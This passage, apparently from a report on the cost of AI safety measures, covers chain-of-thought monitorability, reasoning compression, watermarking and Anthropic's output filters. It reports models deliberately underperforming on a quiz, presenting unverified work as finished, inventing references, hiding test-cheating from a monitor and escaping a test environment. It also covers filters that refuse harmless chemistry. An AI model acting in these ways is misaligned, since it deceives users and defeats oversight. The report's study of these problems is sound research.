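The translator removed almost all of the accuracy loss, but it requires more computing because the system has to generate a second text for every solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They saw only that the text became shorter and more structured during training.

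Separating the jobs also limits what an overseer can learn. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as letting a reader verify a solution, regardless of how the model reached it. That is enough for a mathematics problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But an overseer monitoring an AI agent often needs to know what the agent was trying to do, and a translation written afterwards may leave that out. The game also needs problems with known answers, and its models had little training beyond predicting text and imitating written derivations. The 20 points are therefore weak evidence about the penalty for a current reasoning model.

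### Keeping the reasoning in one language

Reinforcement learning can also make a model switch between languages in the middle of its reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, saw this while training its reasoning model R1 and added a language-consistency reward, which rose with the share of words in the chain of thought written in the target language. The company reported that the reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but used it because it made the reasoning more readable.

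Preventing a model from switching languages while it reasons can lower its accuracy. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on questions in Chinese. Restricting the decoder to Chinese lowered accuracy on MATH500 problems by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. The paper attributes the rise to the model reasoning better in Chinese than in English on those questions.

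*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a prompt told the model which language to reason in. This made the reasoning easier to audit but lowered accuracy, most of all in languages with little training data. The loss of accuracy depends on how well the model reasons in the required language, and such prompts work only where the model can already sustain long reasoning in it.

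Reasoning in English greatly helps a person who reads only English, but it probably helps an automatic monitor much less if the monitor also reads Chinese, because it can follow most of the reasoning in either language. DeepSeek's small drop in performance is good evidence that a developer will accept some loss to help readers, but it measures the effect of a fairly superficial kind of readability, since reasoning in perfect English can still skip the steps that an overseer needs.

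### Whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning

Researchers have measured readability in several ways. Jose's 2025 study of illegible chains of thought used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. Such a judge can miss a gap in a fluent argument, especially if it is strong enough to fill the gap itself. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) therefore tested whether weak models could use the reasoning.

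The researchers collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They then gave a weak model the first few per cent of a correct chain of thought, asked it to finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer openings. Their main score, transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy over these openings. It is high when the early and middle steps help the weak model, and low when the reasoning makes jumps it can't follow.

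Roytburg and colleagues' rankings only partly support their claim that the most accurate models scored lowest for transfer utility. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and ranked 11th for transfer utility, but Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate and ranked first. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

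They also asked weak monitors to judge whether a chain of thought was correct. The table gives the results for mathematics as an F1 score, which is high only if a monitor catches most of the faulty reasoning and most of what it flags is faulty. One test used errors that another model had planted, and the other used errors that the reasoning models had made on hard problems.

| Model | Accuracy over all tasks | Rank for transfer utility | F1, planted errors | F1, natural errors |
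|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In mathematics, monitors generally did better on models with higher transfer utility. In science, the relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. This is probably because a small monitor can check a mathematical step from the text alone but lacks the factual knowledge to check a claim about chemistry, however clearly the model explains it.

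These differences aren't a penalty in the sense used so far, because the 12 models differ in size, data and training as well as in how they write. GPT-OSS-120B might be just as accurate with fuller reasoning. Fuller reasoning does seem to take more text, since transfer utility rose with length (a correlation of 0.68). The average chain of thought ranged from 686 tokens for Google's Gemma-3-12B to 5,716 for Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B, and longer chains cost a developer more to generate.

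### Paying for monitorability with computing

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's own account of *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. OpenAI tested this in 24 environments of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something about the task, for example by adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can find evidence in the reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour.
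- Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution and ask the monitor which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask the monitor to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) explains that the score is the product of two rates. The first is how often the monitor detects the property when it is present, and the second is how often the monitor clears a case when the property is absent. Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. A monitor that flags everything detects every case with the property but clears none of the others, so it scores 0. One that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.25, and one that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

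To find out what a developer gives up to make a model easier to monitor, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at many levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computation per token, which gives it more room for latent reasoning. OpenAI therefore compared the models at settings where they had the same average score on three capability benchmarks. The smaller model had to reason for longer to reach that score, but it was generally easier to monitor.

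Suppose a large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and a model a tenth of its size needs 15,000 tokens to do equally well. Computing per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the small model uses about 1.5 times as much computing in total, and the monitorability tax is 50%. The user may also wait longer, because the model writes its tokens one after another. OpenAI left this delay out of its comparison.

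OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for a loss of capability. A developer willing to use more computing could let the large model reason a little longer instead of switching to the small one, which would be slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the difference in capability small but gives no overall figure for the tax in either sense. Its chart marks the extra computing only for particular comparisons, and the amount varies with the models and reasoning efforts compared.

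The evidence for the tax is also limited in some respects. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance might explain why the "medium" model's monitorability was well off the trend. The capability benchmarks covered mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects as the training. A small model that keeps up with larger ones on those subjects might fall further behind on unfamiliar work, which would make the tax higher.

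OpenAI tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. The follow-ups generally made the model easier to monitor, especially if it had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the new information came from the chain of thought the model wrote before replying to the follow-up, rather than from the reply itself. These preliminary results suggest that a developer could run a model with little compute by default and have it reason more only when a response looks suspicious.

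Monitoring also takes computing power. In OpenAI's tests, larger monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped more when the monitor had access to the chain of thought than when it had only actions and answers. Readable reasoning can therefore spare an overseer some computing, even though the developer needs more.

### What compression saves and what it removes

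Many developers want shorter reasoning because it makes a model cheaper and faster to run. Bakker and Anwar measured what an overseer loses when reasoning is shortened. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a method that rewards short answers. The model answered each question eight times. If all eight answers were correct, the training penalised those longer than the median. Otherwise, it scored the answers only on correctness.

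A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then gave each chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4, one for coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and one for legibility (whether a person can follow it). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of these two scores. The table shows results on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

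| GPT-OSS-120B | Median reasoning tokens, GPQA | Monitorability, GPQA | Accuracy, GPQA | Accuracy, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.794 | 50.4% | 77.9% |
| Compressed | 261 | 3.480 | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| Compressed, then extra training | 384 | 3.657 | 46.6% | 64.2% |
| Original, then extra training | 1,269 | 3.844 | 49.6% | 80.8% |

Compression shortened the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond by 70% and lowered the monitorability score by 8%. Coverage alone fell further, from 3.670 to 3.235, so the compressed model mostly left steps out and did not become much harder to follow. Compression also made the model less accurate, with a fall of 19 points on AIME. Bakker and Anwar call the loss of accuracy slight, but the fall on AIME is large, and a developer with no interest in oversight might reject the compressed model for that alone.

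The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar propose as a remedy rewards mutual information, which here measures how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model responds several times to the same prompt. For each output, the training compares its probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all the chains of thought in the group:

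reward = ln [probability after its own reasoning / average probability after all the reasoning in the group] ÷ length of the output

Suppose a model attempts a programming task twice, writing an honest solution the first time and a program that cheats on the tests the second. If both chains of thought say only "I'll write the function now", each program is as likely after one chain of thought as after the other. The ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the reasoning gets no reward. If the second chain of thought instead says that the model will copy in the expected results, the cheating program might have a probability of 0.8 after that text and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.8/0.5 is 0.47, so this chain of thought is rewarded for revealing the plan.

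Two further features are meant to stop the model from gaming the training. The training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so the model can't raise its reward just by improving those that are already clear. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without that penalty, a model could score well by inventing a private code, in which an innocent phrase reliably preceded a cheating program. No monitor is used in the training, so the model doesn't learn what any particular monitor checks for.

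On GPQA-Diamond, the extra training recovered 56.3% of the monitorability lost to compression and kept 80.2% of the token savings, both measured against the original model. The reasoning became 47% longer than the compressed model's. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, by 1.2 on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, and by 5.4 on AIME, but stayed below the original model's on all three. The training recovered less of the lost monitorability outside the science questions it used, at 42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME.

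A developer could have got a similar result by compressing less. Bakker and Anwar also saved the model halfway through compression, after 100 of 200 steps. The table compares this version with the model that was fully compressed and then trained further.

| Test | Halfway through compression | Full compression, then extra training |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.617 at 367 tokens | 3.657 at 384 tokens |
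| MMLU-Pro | 3.910 at 115 tokens | 3.908 at 119 tokens |
| AIME | 3.734 at 1,583 tokens | 3.685 at 1,637 tokens |

At almost equal lengths, the two versions were about equally easy to monitor on average. The extra training helped more with the worst cases on GPQA-Diamond, where the least monitorable of four attempts scored 3.444 on average, against 3.335 for the half-compressed model. Overall, though, much of the monitorability that the extra training recovered came with added tokens. Likewise, the original, uncompressed model gained 0.05 in monitorability as its reasoning grew by 44%.

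The method looks more useful for models that have learned to hide what they are doing. Bakker and Anwar trained a small Qwen model to pass the visible tests in programming tasks while keeping a monitor from noticing when it cheated. The trained model cheated in 86.3% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After further training with the method, it cheated in 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating. The share of fully correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other programs, compared with 3.9% under the full method.

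In that experiment accuracy and monitorability rose together, mainly because the model moved from hidden cheating to ordinary problem-solving. But Bakker and Anwar had deliberately damaged the model, so the gains show how well the method repairs a damaged model, not whether an undamaged one would lose anything from it.

### Monitorability that rises without being a goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes makes a model easier to monitor, even though nobody rewards the model for that. OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two of its large training runs and then changed little. If ordinary training always had this effect, developers would get readable reasoning without sacrificing capability. Xiong and colleagues tested how much the effect depends on the training data.

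They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (meeting stated requirements for a response) or a mixture of these. They rewarded only correct answers and proper format. In most of the monitorability tests, they added a hint to a question to check whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had influenced the answer. The table shows the change in OpenAI's score (from 0 to 1), averaged over both models.

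| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Xiong and colleagues probably overstate the early gains somewhat, because they took the best result within the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it clearly harder to monitor on code and on a test of whether it was concealing its abilities. Adding a final stage of instruction-following training to a model already trained on the other three kinds of data raised its peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.420 to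 0.566 for the DeepSeek model. Part of that rise may come from the extra training steps.

Monitorability and capability were positively correlated for some combinations of model and subject and negatively correlated for others. Training only on instruction following made the models easier to monitor without the general rise in capability that most other data produced. Letting the models write longer responses during training could improve performance while reducing the gain in monitorability. A developer can therefore gain some monitorability without losing capability by choosing the right data, but can't count on a model becoming easier to monitor as it becomes more capable.

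Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the rise in monitorability. It coincided with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, but they found no sign that the model's answers depended more on its reasoning. This makes the gain less reassuring, because a model that pays closer attention to the prompt may just mention a hint more often. That helps a monitor in this test, but it doesn't make the written reasoning a better record of how the model decides.

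### Readable reasoning that doesn't match the answer

A person can follow every sentence of a chain of thought and still come away with the wrong idea of what the model is doing. Bakker and Anwar collect published cases in which the reasoning pointed one way and the output went another:

- A version of OpenAI's o3, trained to avoid scheming, worked out all ten answers to a quiz correctly. It then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones.
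- Claude Opus 4.5 reached the fraction 27903/32768 in a competition problem and wrote that the two numbers add up to 237. The sum is false, but 237 was the official answer, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had memorised it.
- GPT-5.6 Sol recognised in its reasoning that it lacked the tools for a coding task, and often considered explaining this to the user. Its final response could nevertheless present unverified work as finished.

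An overseer can sometimes catch mismatches like these. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't look up real references, then gave the user what appeared to be invented ones, so a monitor that read the reasoning had good evidence of the deception. The GPT-5.6 Sol case is worse because the reasoning suggested a more honest answer than the user received. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, more often wrote that it would proceed as though the changes had gone through, which gave a monitor some warning.

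Readable reasoning can also have little effect on the answer. Bakker and Anwar tested for this by cutting a chain of thought at every eighth sentence, having the model continue many times from each cut, and counting how often it reached the same final answer. If the count changed sharply between two cuts, the sentences between them had probably affected the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought contained at least one stretch that very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On a set of ethical judgments, the figure for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was 15%. The test can miss gradual changes, so the remaining chains of thought may still have affected the answer. In many of them, though, the answer may have been fixed before the model wrote anything.

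Training a model to reason readably can therefore lengthen its chains of thought without helping the overseer much. On the ethical judgments, the extra training stage nearly doubled the average chain of thought, from 32.7 to 61.4 sentences. The share of chains with at least one consequential stretch rose from 15% to 18%, with a 95% interval for the change of −3 to +10 percentage points.

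## Costs measured on live traffic

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions, and most had known answers. A company that runs a public model can also test a restriction on real requests, with their vague wording, long attached documents and everyday subjects. With millions of requests, it can detect a much smaller average effect than a laboratory can. Google has published such a test for a watermark, and Anthropic has published figures for its output filters.

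Averages over live traffic can hide serious harm. If a restriction ruins a task that makes up one request in a thousand, the average barely changes. People who leave after a bad answer often do so without rating it, and a user who doesn't notice an invented drug name may give the answer a thumbs-up.

### How SynthID-Text picks a token

Dathathri and colleagues describe the steps of the knockout tournament that SynthID-Text runs for each token:

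1. The system combines the last four tokens with a secret key to make a seed, a number that fixes the random-looking scores in the next step.
2. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws the contestants from the model's next-token distribution. A three-round tournament needs eight, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. It pairs the contestants at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-round score goes through, and chance settles ties.
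5. The winners meet in new pairs, where the second-round scores decide, and so on. The system writes the last token left.

In the earlier sentence about a company's profit, suppose the eight draws are "large" five times, "big" twice and "huge" once. In the first round, "large" scores 0 and the other two words score 1. Two copies of "large" are paired with each other, so one goes through, and the other three lose to the two copies of "big" and the one "huge". In the second round, "big" scores 0 and the others score 1, which leaves "large" against "huge". If "huge" scores higher in the final, the system writes "huge", a word the model gave a probability of 15%.

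When a match has two contestants, both come from the model's own distribution and each is equally likely to win over random keys, so the winner follows the same distribution. This does not hold with three contestants. If two are "large" and one is "big", "large" should win two thirds of the time, but it wins only 58% of the time because its two copies share one score. Matches with more than two contestants therefore distort the text, though they also leave a stronger trace.

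For any one key, let G be the total probability of the tokens that score 1. A round multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − G and the probability of every other token by 1 − G. If "big" and "vast" score 1, G is 0.25, and their combined probability rises from 25% to 44%. In the chemical formula, where the right symbol has a probability of 99.5%, a single round can lower it no further than 99.0%. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take over a billion draws per token, so a faster version works on the whole vocabulary at once.

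To detect the watermark, a program with the key recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text. It is higher for marked text because the winner of a match between two different tokens has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time. A match between two copies of the same token adds no evidence, so the watermark is weak in predictable text.

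To avoid the repetition that recurring contexts caused in Aaronson's method, SynthID-Text marks only the first token that follows a given context and samples normally when that context recurs. In the usual setting, it clears its record of these contexts after each response, so two responses to the same prompt can be sampled with the same scores, which makes them more alike.

On Gemma 7B, a small open Google model, the tournament raised the time per token by only 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. A green list raised it by 0.28%. The tournament's extra work doesn't grow with the model, so it should be a smaller share of the total time for larger models.

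Commercial systems often speed up generation with speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues found two ways to combine the watermark with speculative sampling. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow generation, and the other keeps the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect.

### The test on 20 million Gemini responses

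Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Over about 20 million responses, users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and their thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Dathathri and colleagues define the two rates as shares of all ratings received. These shares add up to 100%, so they must change by the same number of percentage points in opposite directions. The published figures don't, so they may be relative changes, but both are tiny under any interpretation.

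The smallest effect the test could have detected depends on the number of ratings, which the paper does not give. The table shows the smallest true difference the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes half of all ratings are positive, which makes the estimates slightly cautious.

| Share of responses that users rated | Ratings in each group | Smallest detectable change in the thumbs-up share |
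|---|---|---|
| All | 10 million | 0.06 percentage points |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.6 percentage points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 percentage points |

Few users rate every answer, so one of the lower rows is probably more accurate. Even the figures in the last row would rule out a large fall in average ratings.

The test could easily miss a loss confined to one subject. Suppose one rated response in a hundred concerned medicine and the watermark turned a tenth of all medical ratings from positive to negative. The overall thumbs-up share would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, which a test with 100,000 ratings in each group would usually fail to detect.

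Google also assigned each query, rather than each person, to one of the two versions. Anyone who used Gemini regularly could have received both watermarked and unwatermarked responses, so the test can't show whether a watermark makes people use the product less. People who saw one response at a time also wouldn't notice that responses to the same prompt had become more alike.

A smaller experiment covers some of these gaps. Raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions that call for an explanation. They found no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Side-by-side comparison makes small differences easier to see, but raters without specialist knowledge would still miss many factual errors. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the distortion-free version of SynthID-Text does not noticeably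 harm ordinary chatbot answers, but much weaker evidence about its effect on specialist work.

### Filters that read a response as it appears

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the computing and false refusals added by its own family of filters, called Constitutional Classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Its "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples from the list, and Anthropic uses them to train two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the response.

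As the response appears on the user's screen, the output classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. The classifier learns from labeled complete responses by predicting the final label from every partial version. Later in training, the highest estimate so far in a response counts for more, because one high estimate ends the response and a lower one afterwards can't restore it.

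The system can't take back text that the user has already seen. In a test on 10,000 harmful attempts, it stopped too late in 1.17% of them. Waiting for the full response would avoid this problem but would leave users with an empty screen until then. Anthropic also accepted a slightly less accurate type of output classifier because it made reading token by token simpler.

An early, very strict prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then added many more examples of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. With the prototype's constitution, which covered several kinds of weapons of mass destruction, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on live traffic. The better-known figure, a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, is for the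 improved method with a constitution limited to chemical weapons.

### What the 2025 version added

The chemical-weapons filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this figure from Anthropic's list prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, so it is an estimate of the added computing, not a measurement.

Most of that overhead came from reading requests. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input, which includes earlier conversation and attached documents, and only about 600 tokens of output. Because both classifiers used models of the same size, the output classifier accounts for about 3% of the overhead, or less than one of the 23.7 percentage points.

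The rise in refusals, 0.38 percentage points, amounts to 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's short account of the work, calls the rise not statistically significant, but that does not mean the filter had no effect. Anthropic's error bars treat the refusal rates with and without the filter as separate measurements, although a filter placed on top of a model can only add refusals. If the same conversations went through both versions, the filter caused the 19 extra refusals, and the true rate of added refusals was probably between about 2 and 6 per thousand.

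### A cheap probe before the expensive classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's next system works on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system checks all traffic using little compute and runs a stronger classifier only on traffic that looks suspicious.

The first stage is an activation probe. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies them by fixed weights, adds up the results and turns the total into a score for harmful content. It also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with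 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the response together with the request. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged and refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 2,000. Many false alarms from the probe are tolerable because each one uses extra computing but doesn't by itself block the response.

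An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives a simple formula for the saving:

total cost = cost of the first stage + share sent on × cost of the second stage

In its illustrative figures, a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computing and a large separate classifier uses 25%. If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%. That study tested only the classification of requests and included no direct attacks on the probes, so it is better evidence about computing use than about security.

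Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the finished system would add roughly 1% to the computing required if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. The percentage depends on the model being guarded, since the same filter adds proportionally less computing to a larger model.

### Whether refusals really fell by 87%

Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate on harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In requests per thousand, that would be a fall from 3.8 to 0.5. But the two figures measure different things:

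| | 2025 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Rise in refusals over the unguarded model | All queries the classifier flagged |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations | One month of traffic |
| Forbidden content | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

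The difference in units could greatly affect the estimated fall. If a conversation contained five queries and flags occurred independently, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect 0.25% of conversations, and the fall would be about a third instead of 87%. Flags probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make the real fall larger than a third. The 2026 figure also includes any correct flags, so the number of harmless queries refused may be lower than 0.5 per thousand.

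Cunningham and colleagues offer a better comparison, reporting refusal rates on live traffic for four designs. The last column gives the number of serious weaknesses that paid testers found per million attempts, a rough measure of how well each design protects the model.

| Design | Computing, relative to the previous generation | Refusals per thousand queries | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
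|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.73 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and response together | 150% | 0.38 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.36 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.50 | 5.1 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about 32% from the previous generation to the finished system, a useful gain but much less than 87%. The finished system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Its main advantage is that computing fell by more than 96% while protection improved. However, the last column is based on few cases, since testers found only one serious weakness in the finished system and two in the single classifier.

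Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on real traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them. This is a safe way to count refusals, but it doesn't measure how people would have reacted to them, such as by rephrasing the question and getting an answer, or by moving to a competitor.

### Who bears the false refusals

Even when the average increase in refusals is small, almost all of it can fall on a small group of users. If all of the 3.8 extra refusals per thousand requests came from users who send 1% of requests, another 38% of those users' requests would be refused. Sharma and colleagues' tests of the 2025 chemical-weapons filter suggest that its refusals similarly fall disproportionately on chemists.

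| Harmless material | Blocked by the filter, per thousand |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 3.8 |
| Users' chemistry conversations | 34 |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam | 15 |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, at graduate level | 260 |

The second row comes from 1,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The model had already refused 3.6% of them, and the filter blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the rise on ordinary traffic. The filter did worst on the graduate-level questions, blocking more than a quarter of them. Exam questions are not typical requests, even from chemists, but the pattern is bad for experts, who have the most use for a model's advanced knowledge.

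Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. Sharma and colleagues infer from this that the filter had too little knowledge to distinguish difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry, and they expect better models to reduce the problem. The 2026 probe may increase such mistakes, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the finished system, a second classifier reviews those flags, which should remove many of them.

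Developers can test for false refusals before release with over-refusal benchmarks, which are collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 5 percentage points of refusals on one such benchmark, OR-Bench, and no more than 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The looser limit on OR-Bench makes sense because its requests are borderline by design, so a 5% refusal rate there does not mean that 5% of users will be refused.

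OR-Bench is still a weak guide to what a biologist or chemist will experience. It covers many kinds of apparent danger rather than concentrating on weapons science, so a filter could pass it and still block a lot of ordinary laboratory work. A developer also can't use a benchmark as an independent test of a filter that was tuned on it. Refusal rates from live traffic for each profession or subject would be more informative than either the benchmark or the overall average.

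### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

Monitoring an AI agent can take much more computing than filtering a chatbot for one kind of content. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards after its models escaped a restricted environment during a test of their hacking skills and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and OpenAI will not bill customers for it.

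The 20% applies only to what OpenAI considers its riskiest work. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) later described the figure as the extra computing OpenAI uses for "watching its own systems", which could suggest a fifth of the company's computing. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would raise the company's total by 2%.

OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, presents the monitoring as part of a wider effort to develop and internally test its models more safely, including more monitoring of their chains of thought. The 20% is therefore mainly evidence about oversight inside a company. It can't be compared directly with the 1% that Anthropic reports for a filter on customers' conversations, because an internal monitor has to look for many kinds of misbehaviour in long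 records of an agent's reasoning and actions, while Anthropic's filter looks for a few kinds of dangerous information.

OpenAI now uses a layered design much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a human response. If the probes can screen out most harmless activity, as they do for Anthropic, the cost of monitoring could fall well below 20%. This reduction is harder to achieve when an agent misbehaves in an unfamiliar way, because probes can only detect patterns similar to those in their training data.

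## How a performance penalty could push developers to drop a restriction

A developer that can afford a restriction may still drop it if competitors do without one. The argument for expecting this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The restriction makes the model worse, slower or more expensive.
2. Buyers notice the difference and care about it.
3. Rival developers don't bear the same cost.
4. The safety benefit goes mostly to people other than the developer and its customers.
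5. The developer therefore loses more than it gains by keeping the restriction, and drops it.

### Evidence that would test the premises

The experiments so far test whether a restriction lowers performance. But the loss that matters for a business decision is the one that remains after the developer has found the way to apply the restriction that reduces performance least. For example, few developers would keep putting a model's reasoning inside JSON after learning that they could format only the answer with almost no loss.

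To find out whether buyers notice the performance penalty, a company could apply a restriction to randomly chosen customers for several months and count how many left. Google's watermark test on Gemini did not measure how many customers left.

*State of AI* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from traffic on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. It reports that even modest changes in quality or speed can shift models' shares of programming work from week to week. But about 40% of the customers who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using that model in the fifth month. The study attributes this to the model being the first to solve their problem. OpenRouter's customers can compare models easily, so they probably switch more readily than most buyers.

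Whether rivals face the same performance penalty depends on which restrictions they have adopted and on whether a law or an agreement binds them all. The number of rivals also matters, because with more sellers, at least one is more likely to offer an unrestricted model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that a standard index of concentration in the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so the fall is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized competitors to about five.

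The safety benefit of restricting a model goes mostly to others unless customers pay extra for a restricted model, or lawsuits and lost business make the developer pay for the harm it causes. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that either incentive is strong enough in AI. An AI system can harm people who never used it, just as faulty brakes can injure pedestrians as well as the person who bought the car. Buyers also can't judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't adjust what they pay for it. They don't see the attacks that a monitor prevents, although they notice immediately when answers are slow.

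Competition can also encourage safety when accidents harm the competing companies themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells a language model to rival firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies suffer when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, so each can gain an advantage by making it safer. They generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. However, Tsoy models everyday errors rather than catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the language model less useful, so the analysis leaves out the performance penalty discussed here.

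### A race between two teams

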